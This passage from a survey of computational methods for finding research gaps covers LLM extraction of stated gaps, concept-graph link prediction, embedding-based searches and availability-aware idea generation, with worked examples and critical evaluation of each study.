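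Newer models have superseded all seven, so the scores don't show what current LLMs can do. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared three newer tools on articles about the Spanish plume, a flow of warm air from Iberia that can set off thunderstorms farther north. Claude listed gaps that authors had stated, such as how convection starts overnight, and gave their sources, which makes the gaps easier to check. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, presented its gaps as its own inferences from comparing articles. An expert reviewer rated Claude's answer highest but complained that all three tools included gaps much broader than the subject. These are one person's opinions of three answers.

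### Inferring gaps that nobody states

To find implicit gaps, Salem and colleagues ask the model for a short argument in four parts, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people justify claims. The claim is the gap, the grounds are the passages that support it, and the warrant is a sentence explaining why they support it. Finally, the model labels the claim "more probable" or "less probable".

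In the earlier mouse example, the grounds are the marker's improvement in mice and its weak correlation with patients' health, and the claim is that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients. A suitable warrant would be that improving a marker is poor evidence of a benefit when the marker correlates weakly with patients' health. A reader can check whether the passages report the two findings and separately judge whether the warrant is sound. But even if the findings are reported and the warrant is sound, the claim could be false, because another paper may report a trial in patients, and reasoning from one paragraph can't rule that out.

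Salem and colleagues hid the sentences at the end of each paragraph that stated a direction for future work, and asked the models to infer them. A smaller language model then estimated the probability that each inferred claim and the hidden statement implied one another. A probability above 0.4 counted as a match, and a paragraph counted as a success if at least one claim matched, even if the others were wrong. GPT-5 succeeded on 179 of the 212 paragraphs (84.4%), but it needed three worked examples in its instructions. Without them, its answers became vague restatements and speculation, and its accuracy dropped sharply.

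The models put between 10% and 24% of their correct claims in the "less probable" bucket. This range would be informative only alongside the share of incorrect claims put in the same bucket.

A more basic problem than the lenient scoring is that the authors stated the hidden gaps themselves and wrote the rest of each paragraph to lead up to them. A gap that nobody has noticed has no such paragraph around it, and the relevant facts may be pages apart or in different papers. The success rate on gaps that no one has stated is therefore probably much lower than 84.4%.

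The complete articles avoid part of this problem. GPT-4o proposed gaps and future directions from each one, and 18 of the corresponding authors judged the proposals for their own papers. Of these, 83.3% agreed that the gaps were factually true, while 56% fully agreed and 25.9% partly agreed that the questions were still open. The authors judged only 65% of the proposed directions valid, and rejected the others mainly as infeasible, for example because the technology or the money wasn't available. Few people are better placed to judge these gaps, but 18 is a small number, and it is hard to know how good 83.3% is without a comparison with gaps proposed by people.

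### What authors choose to admit

Authors often state a gap to justify the paper that fills it or to set up their next one. They also have reasons to admit some weaknesses more readily than others. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, studied this using 16,067 Limitations sections from two leading conferences on language processing, which have required one in each paper since late 2022. An LLM classified the statements, with an F1 score of 0.80 against human labels.

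Between 2020 and 2025, the share of sections in which authors admitted a limited scope rose from about 30% to over 65%. Typically, they wrote that they had tested only certain models and that the findings might not hold for larger ones. At one of the conferences, the average number of different kinds of limitation per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.0, though the sections did not get longer. Authors may have become more open, and the rapid spread of LLMs probably also influenced what they wrote. But authors risk little by admitting that a study was small, and a program that counts such admissions will rank scope as the field's biggest problem even if it isn't.

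The order of the statements suggests that authors try to soften their admissions. When the statement after a limitation was not another limitation, it was future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% if the order were random. Authors also put strong results just before a limitation more often than expected by chance. In 90 papers from 2025, the section contained no stated limitation. Some of these only proposed extending the work "beyond A and B", so readers had to infer that the authors had tested only A and B. Thaeprasit and colleagues accept that their method captures "what is said rather than what is true".

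LLMs can reproduce this bias when asked to criticise a paper. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) reports that models without special prompting usually repeat the limitations the authors reported and miss deeper problems with the method. It proposes dividing the work among several LLMs, one of which puts the criticised paper in the context of the papers it cites and those that cite it.

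### The criticism of gap-spotting

Even if authors described every gap honestly, their gaps might be a poor guide to important research. The management scholars Mats Alvesson and Jörgen Sandberg have argued this about their own field. *Ways of constructing research questions* (Sandberg and Alvesson, 2011) reviewed 52 articles in organisation studies and found that the most common way to arrive at a question was to spot a gap in the literature. *Generating Research Questions Through Problematization* adds that researchers construct gaps as well as spotting them. Alvesson and Sandberg think a theory becomes interesting and influential by challenging its readers' assumptions, and they recommend "problematization", which means identifying and questioning the assumptions beneath a literature.

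Authors who share an assumption are unlikely to write it down as a gap. For example, a program that collected gap statements from nineteenth-century physics would have found questions about how fast the Earth moves through the ether, but few about whether physics needed an ether.

In a later article with Sandberg, Alvesson (2013) went further, calling the near-total dominance of gap-spotting a primary reason for the shortage of influential theories in management. Tsang (2021) questions the standard behind this complaint, arguing in *What's Wrong with Writing and Publishing Interesting Academic Articles?* that being interesting or counterintuitive is not in itself a virtue of a scientific theory. If so, a study that fills an obvious gap with a dull but correct answer is still worthwhile. This is a good reply to the demand for interesting theories, but it doesn't address the worry that a shared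 assumption may be false.

The dispute has continued in arguments about how to write literature reviews. Kimberly Elsbach and Daan van Knippenberg defended integrative reviews, which combine existing work to develop new knowledge, while Alvesson and Sandberg (2020), in *The Problematizing Review*, proposed reviews that question existing work instead. Alvesson and Sandberg's criticism probably applies less to medicine, where if nobody has run a trial of a common treatment, running one can be well worth it even if it challenges nobody's assumptions.

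### Making an inventory

*Revealing and Exploring the Literature's Known Unknowns* (Boguslav, 2023) describes research as turning unknown unknowns into known unknowns, and eventually into established facts. Extracting stated gaps finds only known unknowns, which are questions that somebody has already asked.

The gaps that authors report are often the right place for a funding agency to start, because it needs to know which problems researchers in a field consider open. The agency can look for gaps that many independent groups report, which reduces the influence of any one author's motives. It also has to check the dates, since later work may have answered an old question. Clinicians have a similar need when a standard treatment fails and they want to know who else has reported the problem. Lahav and colleagues built a search engine for statements of challenges and research directions in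 550,000 COVID-19 papers. In trials with 19 researchers and clinicians, it was better at finding these than PubMed, the most widely used biomedical search tool.

A list of stated gaps also helps someone looking for questions that nobody has asked, because they can discard any candidate that matches an entry.

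## Finding missing links and sparse regions in citation graphs and embeddings

A program can look for questions that nobody has written down by searching for subjects that researchers have studied separately but never together. Swanson did this for one pair of literatures at a time. A graph or an embedding extends the search to a whole field, but it reveals many gaps, and it is hard to decide which are worth studying.

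### Building a concept graph and scoring its missing links

Krenn and Zeilinger (2019), in *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks*, built a concept graph of quantum physics. They collected about 5,000 terms from Wikipedia and the indexes of 13 books, then added phrases that a keyword program found in 100,000 papers. After merging synonyms and deleting mistakes and people's names, they had about 6,300 concepts. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of one of 750,000 physics papers. Each link has the paper's date, so one can reconstruct the graph for any past year.

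Link prediction estimates which unconnected points of such a graph will become connected. The simplest score counts the neighbours that two concepts share. If Γ(*i*) is the set of concepts linked to *i*, the score is

CN(*i*, *j*) = |Γ(*i*) ∩ Γ(*j*)|

This is the number of Bs in Swanson's ABC model. It has the weakness that Arrowsmith's stoplist was meant to fix, which is that some concepts link to almost everything. "Real world" and "experimental result" were among the ten most connected concepts in a graph of AI research that Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built from 143,000 papers. Two concepts that share only "experimental result" have nothing much in common. The Adamic–Adar score gives such neighbours less weight:

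AA(*i*, *j*) = Σ 1 / log *k*(*w*), summed over every shared neighbour *w*

Here *k*(*w*) is the number of links that *w* has.

An invented graph has eleven concepts and ten links. "Fish oil" and "Raynaud's" both link to "blood viscosity". "Fish oil", "gout", "asthma", "migraine", "eczema", "insomnia", "arthritis" and "malaria" all link to "clinical trial". The other 45 pairs of concepts have no link.

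| Unlinked pairs | Shared neighbour | Common neighbours | Adamic–Adar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil and Raynaud's | Blood viscosity (2 links) | 1 | 1.44 |
| Blood viscosity and clinical trial | Fish oil (2 links) | 1 | 1.44 |
| 28 pairs such as gout and malaria | Clinical trial (8 links) | 1 | 0.48 |
| The other 15 pairs | None | 0 | 0 |

Counting common neighbours gives the pair fish oil and Raynaud's the same score as the pair gout and malaria. Adamic–Adar scores the first pair three times as high as the second. A clinical trial that measures blood viscosity would be a sensible way to test the link between fish oil and Raynaud's.

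### When an empty pair is surprising

Ten thousand concepts make about 50 million pairs. To find the conspicuous gaps among them, one can compare the number of papers that mention both concepts with the number that chance would predict. If *n*₁ papers mention the first concept, *n*₂ mention the second, and the corpus has *N* papers, the expected number is

*E* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *N*

In a corpus of 100,000 papers, two concepts found in 4,000 and 1,000 papers should appear together in about 40 if they are independent. If they never appear together, something other than chance explains the gap, because the probability of that happening by chance is about e^(−40), or 4 in a billion billion. Two concepts found in 100 papers each should appear together in only 0.1 papers on average, and the probability that they share none is about 90%. Among 50 million such pairs, about 45 million would share no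 papers by chance alone.

Researchers who map a literature use a related calculation to measure how strongly two concepts are linked. *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?* (Van Eck and Waltman, 2009) recommends the association strength, which is proportional to the observed number of joint papers divided by the number expected by chance. The more popular cosine measure divides the observed number by the square root of the product of the two concepts' paper counts, which favours common concepts. In a corpus of 100,000 papers, two concepts that appear in 10,000 papers each and share 1,000 have a cosine of 0.1, while two that appear in 1,000 each and share 10 have a cosine of 0.01, even though both pairs appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. Both measures equal zero for every pair that has never appeared together, whether chance predicted 40 joint papers or 0.1, so a gap-finder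 has to rank these pairs by the expected number itself.

Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser (2017), in *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature*, looked for gaps between the subject headings that indexers assign to medical papers. Their 20 searches covered papers from 1987 to 2005 on subjects such as autism and meiosis. They counted a pair of headings as a gap if at least ten papers in the field would be expected to have both by chance, but none did. They found 5,221 gaps. A tool in the search engine *Anne O’Tate* now applies a similar rule to any set of papers a user retrieves from PubMed, and can then run an Arrowsmith search for terms that might bridge each gap.

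Over the next five years, researchers filled an average of 30.7% of the gaps in each field, and a quarter of all gaps across the fields combined. The articles that filled them averaged 65 citations, compared with 52 for other articles on the same subjects. The difference in citations is modestly encouraging, but it covers only the gaps that researchers chose to fill.

The formula assumes that concepts are independent, meaning that a paper on one is as likely as any other paper to mention the second. The medical results show that this is far from true. The fields grew by about half in those five years, so if concepts were independent, even the least conspicuous gap should have gained roughly five new joint papers. Nearly all the gaps should therefore have closed, but three quarters of them stayed open.

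Two concepts can lack a shared paper for several reasons. Some of the gaps that Peng and colleagues found came from indexing rules. Indexers generally choose the most specific heading that fits, so a heading and its broader parent rarely appear on the same paper. Other pairs had little biological meaning. Two concepts may also be alternatives, such as rival methods for the same measurement, and most papers need only one. A technique that fell out of use in 1990 is also unlikely to share a paper with a material first made in 2010.

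The assumption fails worst in a broad corpus. Suppose half of the 100,000 papers are on botany and half on astronomy. A concept found in 4,000 botany papers and one found in 1,000 astronomy papers would still be expected to appear together in 40 papers, though it is unsurprising that they never do. Peng and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating expected counts within one field at a time, but this also removes many of the distant connections that interested Swanson.

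The expected count also misses good gaps between rare concepts. By 2012, 60 abstracts in Krenn and Zeilinger's corpus had mentioned interaction-free measurement (detecting an object without disturbing it) and 33 had mentioned the Leggett–Garg inequality, a test of whether large objects obey quantum mechanics. The number of joint papers expected by chance was below 0.01. A paper published online in 2014 combined the two and received about 100 citations within four years. Shared neighbours were a better clue, because the two concepts had about 23% of theirs in common.

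### Forecasting which links will form

To learn which features of a pair matter, Krenn and Zeilinger calculated 17 properties of each unlinked pair, including how many links each concept had, how many neighbours they shared and how many short paths connected them. They trained a neural network to predict from these properties which pairs would be linked five years later. Given the 2012 graph, it predicted the links of 2017 with an AUC of 0.85. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They tested only pairs that shared less than 20% of their neighbours, since concepts that share more are often near-synonyms. This sensible rule would have excluded the pair of interaction-free measurement and the Leggett–Garg inequality.

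The later graph of AI research had 64,719 concepts and almost 18 million links. Krenn and colleagues compared ten methods on it, several of them from a public competition. The best reached an AUC of about 0.93 for predicting new links, and above 0.995 for predicting links that at least three papers would make. Methods that started from hand-picked features did better than those that learned everything from the raw graph. Counting the neighbours two concepts shared, which requires no learning, came close to the best method. Adding up the links that the two concepts already had beat some of the learned models.

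These results suggest that many of the programs' forecasts are links between popular concepts that are already close to each other. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that a predictable link may not be a surprising one. This is a problem for finding gaps, because researchers have little need for a program to suggest links they are about to make anyway. Low-scoring links are no better a guide, since they include both neglected combinations and absurd ones. One response is to model separately what researchers are likely to think of.

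A program with a high AUC can also produce a very long list of wrong predictions. In *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract concepts from 221,000 abstracts and built a graph of 137,000 of them. They tested their programs on 2 million unlinked pairs, of which only 307 became linked between 2020 and 2022. Their best program combined the graph with embeddings of the concepts and had an AUC of 0.94. At its default cut-off, it found 253 of the 307 links but also predicted links for 165,214 pairs that stayed unlinked. It therefore made about 650 wrong predictions for each right one, which is still ten times the success rate of random choice. Marwitz and colleagues did not try to optimise the cut-off, and a user who read only the top of the list would probably do better.

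Distance made a large difference. Of the 307 new links, 290 joined concepts that already shared a neighbour, and the other 17 joined concepts three steps apart. A program that used only hand-picked graph features found one of the 17, and a program that used only embeddings found six. Those five extra links are some evidence, though limited, that meaning helps with distant pairs.

Marwitz and colleagues also gave personal lists of suggestions to ten materials scientists, who classified 292 of them:

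| Verdict | Suggestions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting or inspiring | 77 | 26% |
| Nonsensical or incomprehensible | 99 | 34% |
| Already published | 71 | 24% |
| Obvious or very general | 36 | 12% |
| Unsure | 9 | 3% |

One interesting suggestion in four is a decent result for a half-hour interview, but the study did not compare the suggestions with random pairs or pairs chosen by a colleague. Some scientists called a combination nonsense, then changed their minds after reading a language model's one-paragraph explanation of how it might work. The explanation may have shown them a real possibility they had missed, or it may have persuaded them because it was well written.

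Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to forecast which new pairs of concepts would attract citations. The AUC was above 0.9 in most tests. It fell to about 0.67 on the later data when the test included only pairs that researchers did go on to link, and the task was to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Most of the apparent skill at predicting impact therefore came from predicting whether anyone would make the link. Gu and Krenn then ranked all 694 million pairs that were still unlinked in January 2023. "Renewable energy" and "cancer cell" came first. They call this pair a very high-risk bet, but it probably ranked first because both subjects are popular.

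Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, found a similar limit with a program that predicts citations from an embedding of a paper's title and abstract. They used the program to choose source papers and to select the best of 32 research ideas that a language model wrote from those papers. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the selected ideas 0.82 points higher for significance than ideas produced without the program, but the difference for novelty was only 0.01.

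### What citations add

Citation graphs give evidence about whether researchers on two subjects read each other's work. Bibliographic coupling counts the references two papers share, and co-citation counts the later papers that cite both. Coupling is available the day a paper appears, while co-citation takes years to build up. Swanson checked both when he showed that the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome were isolated from each other.

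To search a whole field, a program can group papers into clusters by their references and compare the wording of the clusters. Two clusters that cover similar topics but rarely cite each other are candidates for a gap. The expected-count calculation works here too. If the papers in cluster A make 5,000 references to papers in the corpus, and cluster B receives 2% of all the citations, we would expect 100 references from A to B by chance. Finding only three would suggest that the researchers in A don't read the papers in B, provided those papers were available when A's were written.

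The sociologist Ronald Burt called a lack of ties between two groups of people a structural hole, and argued that anyone who bridges one benefits from hearing both groups' ideas. The equivalent in a citation graph is a gap between two clusters that few or no papers connect. Any papers that do connect them are worth reading closely, as Vosgerau's forgotten report on magnesium and migraine was.

A lack of citations between two literatures is weak evidence of a gap, as Swanson's random pairings of substances and diseases showed. Requiring the literatures to share vocabulary removes most of the pointless pairs but keeps some that use the same word for different things, such as blood plasma and fusion plasma. Sometimes citations are missing because researchers in rival schools know each other's work but prefer not to cite it.

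### Sparse regions of an embedding

A program can use an embedding to look for gaps without a list of concepts or citation data. It gives each paper a position based on its title and abstract, finds dense clusters of papers, and searches between them for sparse regions. One simple measure of density is the distance from a point to its twentieth-nearest paper, which is longer in sparser regions.

Sparseness alone is even weaker evidence of a gap in an embedding space than in a graph. Cutting each dimension of a 200-dimensional space in half divides it into 2²⁰⁰ compartments, or about 10⁶⁰, and all the papers ever written could occupy only a minute fraction of these. A search therefore needs to find dense regions on both sides of a hole, as a sign that researchers are active nearby.

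The hole's position is a list of 200 numbers, so the program has to describe the hole in words. It can collect the papers nearest to the hole on each side and ask a language model what a study between them would investigate. The program can then check the answer by embedding it and seeing whether it lands in the hole. If it lands in one of the dense clusters, the model has probably described existing work. There may be no good answer, because a point halfway between two meaningful texts need not correspond to a meaningful text.

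Distances in an embedding depend on the model that produced it. One model may place a paper on fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome among studies of diet, and another among studies of circulation, so a region that is empty in one embedding may be full in another. The choice of model affected the forecasts of Marwitz and colleagues, whose program, using embeddings alone, had an AUC of 0.89 with a language model trained on materials science and 0.85 with a general one. Density also depends on how it is measured, since counting papers within a large radius will hide small gaps.

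Flattening an embedding into a picture creates further errors. Marwitz and colleagues mapped materials science by reducing 768 dimensions to two with UMAP, a program designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. It cannot also preserve all the other distances. On a flat page, at most three points can be equally far from one another, while 768 dimensions allow 769. Four subjects that are all equally related might end up at the corners of a square, where the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides, so opposite corners would look less related. With thousands of points, the program has to split some neighbourhoods, as a flat map of the world cuts through an ocean, and the white space along the cut looks like a gap in research.

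Flattening can also hide real holes. A hollow shell of the kind Luo and Evans looked for would become a filled disc if pressed flat. It is therefore safer to search for holes in the original embedding and use the map only to display them. A hole that appears with several embedding models is also better evidence than one that appears with a single model.

### Predicting materials from word embeddings

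The best-known work with embeddings reverses this search and looks for terms that lie close together but have never appeared together. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected 3.3 million abstracts and kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. They trained a small neural network to use each word to predict the words around it. This gave every word a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Chemical formulas counted as words, so they could compare a material directly with a word for a use.

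Tshitoyan and colleagues chose the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. They predicted that a material was thermoelectric if it scored close to this word but no abstract had mentioned the two together. The compound CsAgGa₂Se₄, for example, was likely to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", which are also associated with thermoelectrics. These words correspond to Swanson's Bs. Anubhav Jain, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that the method could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far".

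To test this, they trained 18 versions of the embedding, one for each year from 2001 to 2018, using only abstracts published before that year, and followed the top 50 predictions from each. On average, these materials were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, which most good thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is fairer, since any materials scientist would first rule out materials without a band gap. One of the top five predictions from the 2009 version, CuGaTe₂, was reported as a thermoelectric in 2012 and is among the best thermoelectrics known. Two of the others were still unstudied in 2019, and both contain toxic or expensive elements.

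Researchers may go on to study a material that turns out to be poor, so the physical evidence matters more. Tshitoyan and colleagues compared their predictions with computed power factors, which are an important part of thermoelectric performance. The top ten predictions had an average power factor 3.6 times that of unstudied candidates and 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. However, computed values are a rough guide, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 with laboratory measurements across 83 materials. The embedding's rankings had a higher correlation with the measurements, at 0.59, but they probably already reflected some of the published results for these materials.

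Many of the gaps had already been filled. Tshitoyan and colleagues searched by hand for the first 150 predictions from the full corpus and found that 48 (32%) had already been studied as thermoelectrics in papers outside it. Marwitz and colleagues' scientists recognised 24% of suggestions as already published. In both studies, the program had still correctly identified these combinations as promising.

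Later work has improved the forecasts. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) repeated the test on the same abstracts with a model that also included the papers' authors, and outperformed the earlier methods by an average of 100%. If knowing who works on what helps this much, the test partly measures what researchers will choose to study, as well as which materials are good. *From Word2Vec to Transformers* (2026) uses text embeddings to screen electrocatalysts. Other researchers now pass pairs of concepts from a graph to a language model, as in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024).

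*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review, treats the 2019 study as the defining demonstration of its kind but identifies a limit of the technique. The embedding gives each word one list of numbers regardless of context, so "strain" has the same position in a paper about bacteria as in one about bending metal. Newer language models give a word a different list in each sentence. Marwitz and colleagues used such a model but averaged the lists for each concept across all the abstracts, because a point in a concept graph needs a single position. Averaging loses much of the context the newer model added.

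## Finding plausible questions that no group of researchers is likely to ask

Link prediction mostly finds work that researchers are about to do anyway, and the links it rates as unlikely include both neglected combinations and absurd ones. A gap-finding tool therefore needs to estimate separately whether a question makes sense and how likely researchers are to think of it.

The second quantity is availability, which Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, estimate from which scientists have worked on which topics. It is named after the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. If many scientists study a combination of topics, others nearby hear about it at conferences and find it easy to imagine. If the topics belong to two communities with no members in common,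 the combination may occur to nobody, even if each topic is well known. Sourati and Evans think this is why nobody had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome before Swanson did.

### Modelling where the researchers are

In Sourati and Evans's network, each paper links its authors to one another and to every material and property it mentions. A program takes random walks through the network, each starting at a property such as ferroelectricity (an electric polarisation that can be reversed). It picks a random paper that mentions the property, then a random author or material from that paper, then another paper with the same author or material, and so on for up to 20 steps. A step through an author represents what that person knows or could learn from a colleague, and a step through a material represents what someone could learn by reading. If walks from a property often reach a material,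 somebody will probably connect the two soon.

*Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* first used the walks to predict discoveries. Adding authors made predictions of new uses for existing drugs 43% more precise. For COVID-19, 36% to 38% of the drugs and vaccines the program picked at the start of 2020 were in clinical trials by the end of the year, compared with 10% for a program that used only text. Being in a trial shows only that somebody thought a treatment was worth testing. Few earlier papers linked coronaviruses directly to the hormone progesterone, but the walks often connected them through papers on immunology and on sex differences in disease. Two trials based on the same reasoning soon followed.

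The network could also predict which researchers would make discoveries. Of the 50 it ranked highest, 40% on average published a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material a year later. Scientists evidently tend to find what is close to them. One reason, Evans says in UChicago News' *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, is that scientists gain influence when others use their ideas, which encourages them "to stay close to the pack".

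### Searching away from them

Sourati and Evans looked for what researchers will miss by giving each candidate two scores, plausibility and distance. Plausibility is the similarity between the material and the property in a word embedding, as in Tshitoyan and colleagues' study. Distance is the number of steps on the shortest path between them through the network of authors. A setting called β, from −1 to 1, determines how the two scores combine. Negative values favour candidates close to researchers, positive values favour distant ones, and at zero only plausibility counts. At either extreme plausibility doesn't count, so the program may propose nonsense.

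For most properties, they used papers published before 2001 and followed the program's top 50 candidates until the end of 2018. As β rose, researchers published fewer of the candidates. For the energy-related properties and about 70% of the diseases, researchers also took longer to reach the ones they did publish. The program was therefore avoiding candidates that researchers were likely to study, but worse candidates would also go unpublished.

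Sourati and Evans therefore needed a measure of quality that didn't depend on what anyone had published. For thermoelectrics they used the computed power factor, and for ferroelectrics an estimate of polarisation. For drugs, they measured how close the drug and the disease were in a network of interacting proteins. They could calculate such scores for 178 of their 404 properties. The share of candidates that researchers went on to discover fell steeply as β passed zero, but the average computed score didn't fall much until β reached about 0.4. The most promising range was 0.2 to 0.3. In some cases, including thermoelectricity, the candidates in this range scored higher than the materials researchers had reported.

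Sourati and Evans take this as evidence that scientists crowd around past successes until little is left to find there. That may be right, but scientists also pass over materials that are poisonous, expensive or unstable, and the power factor measures none of these properties. Closeness in a protein network is an even rougher guide than the power factor, since a drug that acts on the right proteins can make a disease worse. The study included no laboratory tests of the neglected candidates.

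### Reducing a field to 273 idea atoms

A hypothesis that pairs a material with a property is simple, but questions in most fields are more complicated, and no equation can score them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026, revised October), Artiles, Weiss and colleagues tried to find questions that researchers in one such field, the study of LLMs, are unlikely to ask.

Artiles and colleagues collected 16,068 papers from nine conferences held between 2017 and 2025. An LLM condensed each paper to about two pages, then extracted short, self-contained statements of its techniques and insights. A clustering program grouped the resulting 82,255 statements by the similarity of their embeddings, and an LLM wrote a description of each group. The researchers call these 273 descriptions "idea atoms". One atom covers methods for making a model's training data more informative, and another covers turning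 source code into graphs.

The clustering program initially left 62.8% of the statements out of every group. The researchers added these to their nearest groups, in order of similarity, until 80% of all statements were grouped. This raised the average number of atoms per paper from 1.65 to 3.38, which gave the later steps more to learn from. It also made the atoms less precise. The program still leaves out the fifth of statements least like any group, which probably include some of the field's more original ideas. An earlier version of the study, *Alien Science*, divided 7,339 papers into 2,457 much narrower atoms.

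With 273 atoms there are 3,353,896 possible combinations of three. A program can score them all in under 15 minutes.

### Scoring coherence and availability

The coherence score estimates whether a set of atoms could plausibly belong in one paper. Artiles and colleagues trained a small neural network of the same general kind as an LLM, with atoms in place of words, to predict a paper's next atom from those before it. For a set *S* of *k* atoms, the score is the average log-probability:

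*C*(*S*) = (1/*k*) Σ log *p*(atom *t* | the atoms before it)

The order of the atoms affects the score, so the program can average over all six orders of a three-atom set. A high score means that the set resembles combinations in published papers. The score therefore measures how familiar a combination is as much as whether it makes sense, and an excellent combination could score badly if it is unlike any published before.

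The availability score estimates whether a community of researchers is in a position to think of the combination. Two more networks produce embeddings, one for an author's past atoms and one for a candidate set. In training, the program hides two to four of an author's atoms and learns to match them with the rest of that author's work. To score a new set, it measures the set's similarity to each of 39,791 authors and takes the median of the ten highest similarities. A few authors have worked on so many atoms that one of them could make a strange combination look available, and using the median guards against this. The broadest has papers covering 145 of the 273 atoms.

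Sourati and Evans's shortest paths would not have worked here. In LLM research, the papers that contain a given atom together contain 55% of the others, and every atom is within two steps of every other. So a combination can have short paths between all its atoms even if no group of researchers is likely to propose it.

Artiles and colleagues also tested the availability score on authors who first appeared in their corpus in 2025, using a version trained only on earlier papers. They hid three atoms that each author had used in different papers but never together, and had the program match the author to that set. It ranked the author's own set above another author's about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 55% when the target was a real paper by the author, on atoms absent from the author's other work. The score measures something about what people might think of,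 but it only weakly predicts what a particular newcomer will write.

To combine the scores, the program converts each to standard deviations from its average, written *z*, and reverses the sign of availability to get unavailability, *U*. It then takes a weighted average:

*F*(*S*) = (1 − β) × *z*(*C*(*S*)) + β × *z*(*U*(*S*))

Here β runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value gives more weight to unavailability. Three invented combinations show its effect:

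| Combination | Coherence | Unavailability | *F* at β = 0 | *F* at β = 0.4 | *F* at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Unusual but sensible | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Nonsensical | −1.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 1.45 |

When unusualness has a weight of 0.4 in the average, the unusual but sensible combination ranks first. At 0.7, the nonsensical one overtakes it because its very high score for unusualness makes up for its poor score for coherence. Requiring a minimum level of coherence would prevent this.

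Artiles and colleagues generated their ideas at a setting of 0.7. They chose it using scores from an LLM judge, with originality weighted about twice as heavily as coherence. At 0.7, the judge rated the ideas' coherence at 3.44 out of 5, barely above the 3.32 for random combinations. At 0.8, coherence fell to 3.22.

### A worked example

One of the combinations the program selected has these three atoms:

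- formal grammars, which are explicit rules for building sentences or expressions, and which researchers use to generate problems with known answers;
- tests of whether a model's explanation reflects how it really reached its answer, for instance by removing a step the explanation relies on and seeing whether the answer changes;
- self-improvement loops, in which a model generates solutions, keeps those that pass a check, and trains on them.

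The program selects only the atoms, and an LLM, Claude Opus 4.7, turns them into a proposal. In this one, a grammar generates problems of increasing difficulty, a model trains on its own correct solutions, and the researchers test its explanations after each round. The proposal describes a method, but one can recover a research question from it: when a model trains on its own correct answers, do its explanations become more or less faithful to how it works?

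That is a sensible question, and the grammar is useful because it makes the answers easy to check. But the proposal is wrong to claim that the grammar reveals the true causal structure that the explanations should follow, because it reveals only a correct way to solve the problem. If a model reached the right answer by a shortcut, a faithful explanation would describe the shortcut and disagree with the grammar. Somebody would have to find and correct this mistake before running the study. The scores for coherence and availability cannot help, because they apply only to the atoms and not to the argument that connects them.

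### The test on papers from 2025

Artiles and colleagues ran a time-sliced test of whether the scores could predict real research. They rebuilt the atoms and both scoring programs from papers published up to 2024, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 combinations of three. They then mapped the 2025 papers onto these atoms. Papers with exactly three atoms gave 2,424 different combinations, and they counted how many of these were in the program's top 10,000.

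With coherence alone, the program recovered 762, compared with 21.2 expected from random choice, an enrichment of 35.9. This figure is less impressive when broken down by whether the atoms had appeared together before:

| Combinations in 2025 papers | Total | Expected by chance | Recovered at β = 0 | At β = 0.4 | At β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same three atoms as an earlier paper | 299 | 2.6 | 299 | 259 | 14 |
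| Part of a larger set in an earlier paper | 714 | 6.2 | 434 | 154 | 1 |
| Never together in an earlier paper | 1,411 | 12.3 | 29 | 40 | 16 |
| All | 2,424 | 21.2 | 762 | 453 | 31 |

Of the 762 hits, 733 were combinations that researchers had already used. The other 29 were strictly novel, meaning no earlier paper in the corpus had contained all three atoms. These 29 represent an enrichment of 2.35, but the program missed 98% of the new combinations.

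Giving unavailability some weight raised the number of strictly novel hits from 29 to 40 but reduced the other hits by 320, leaving 453 in total. This makes the shortlist worse for forecasting what a field will publish but better for finding gaps, because a combination that researchers have already used is not much of a gap. The share of hits that were novel rose from 3.8% to 8.8%, though more than half of that increase came from losing old combinations. The shortlist still had 10,000 entries, so only one in 250 was a new combination that somebody pursued in 2025.

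A difference of 11 could also be partly luck, especially as 0.4 was one of eleven settings that Artiles and colleagues tried. They have better evidence from the third of the 2025 combinations with the lowest availability. Excluding exact repeats of earlier papers, recovery in that third rose from 5 to 43, about seven times what chance would give. Some rise is expected because the formula favours such combinations. A few papers also moved up sharply. *Judge Decoding*, by Bachmann and colleagues, describes a faster way to generate text and went from 1,489th place to first at settings of 0.5 and 0.6. One of its reviewers had called its approach novel.

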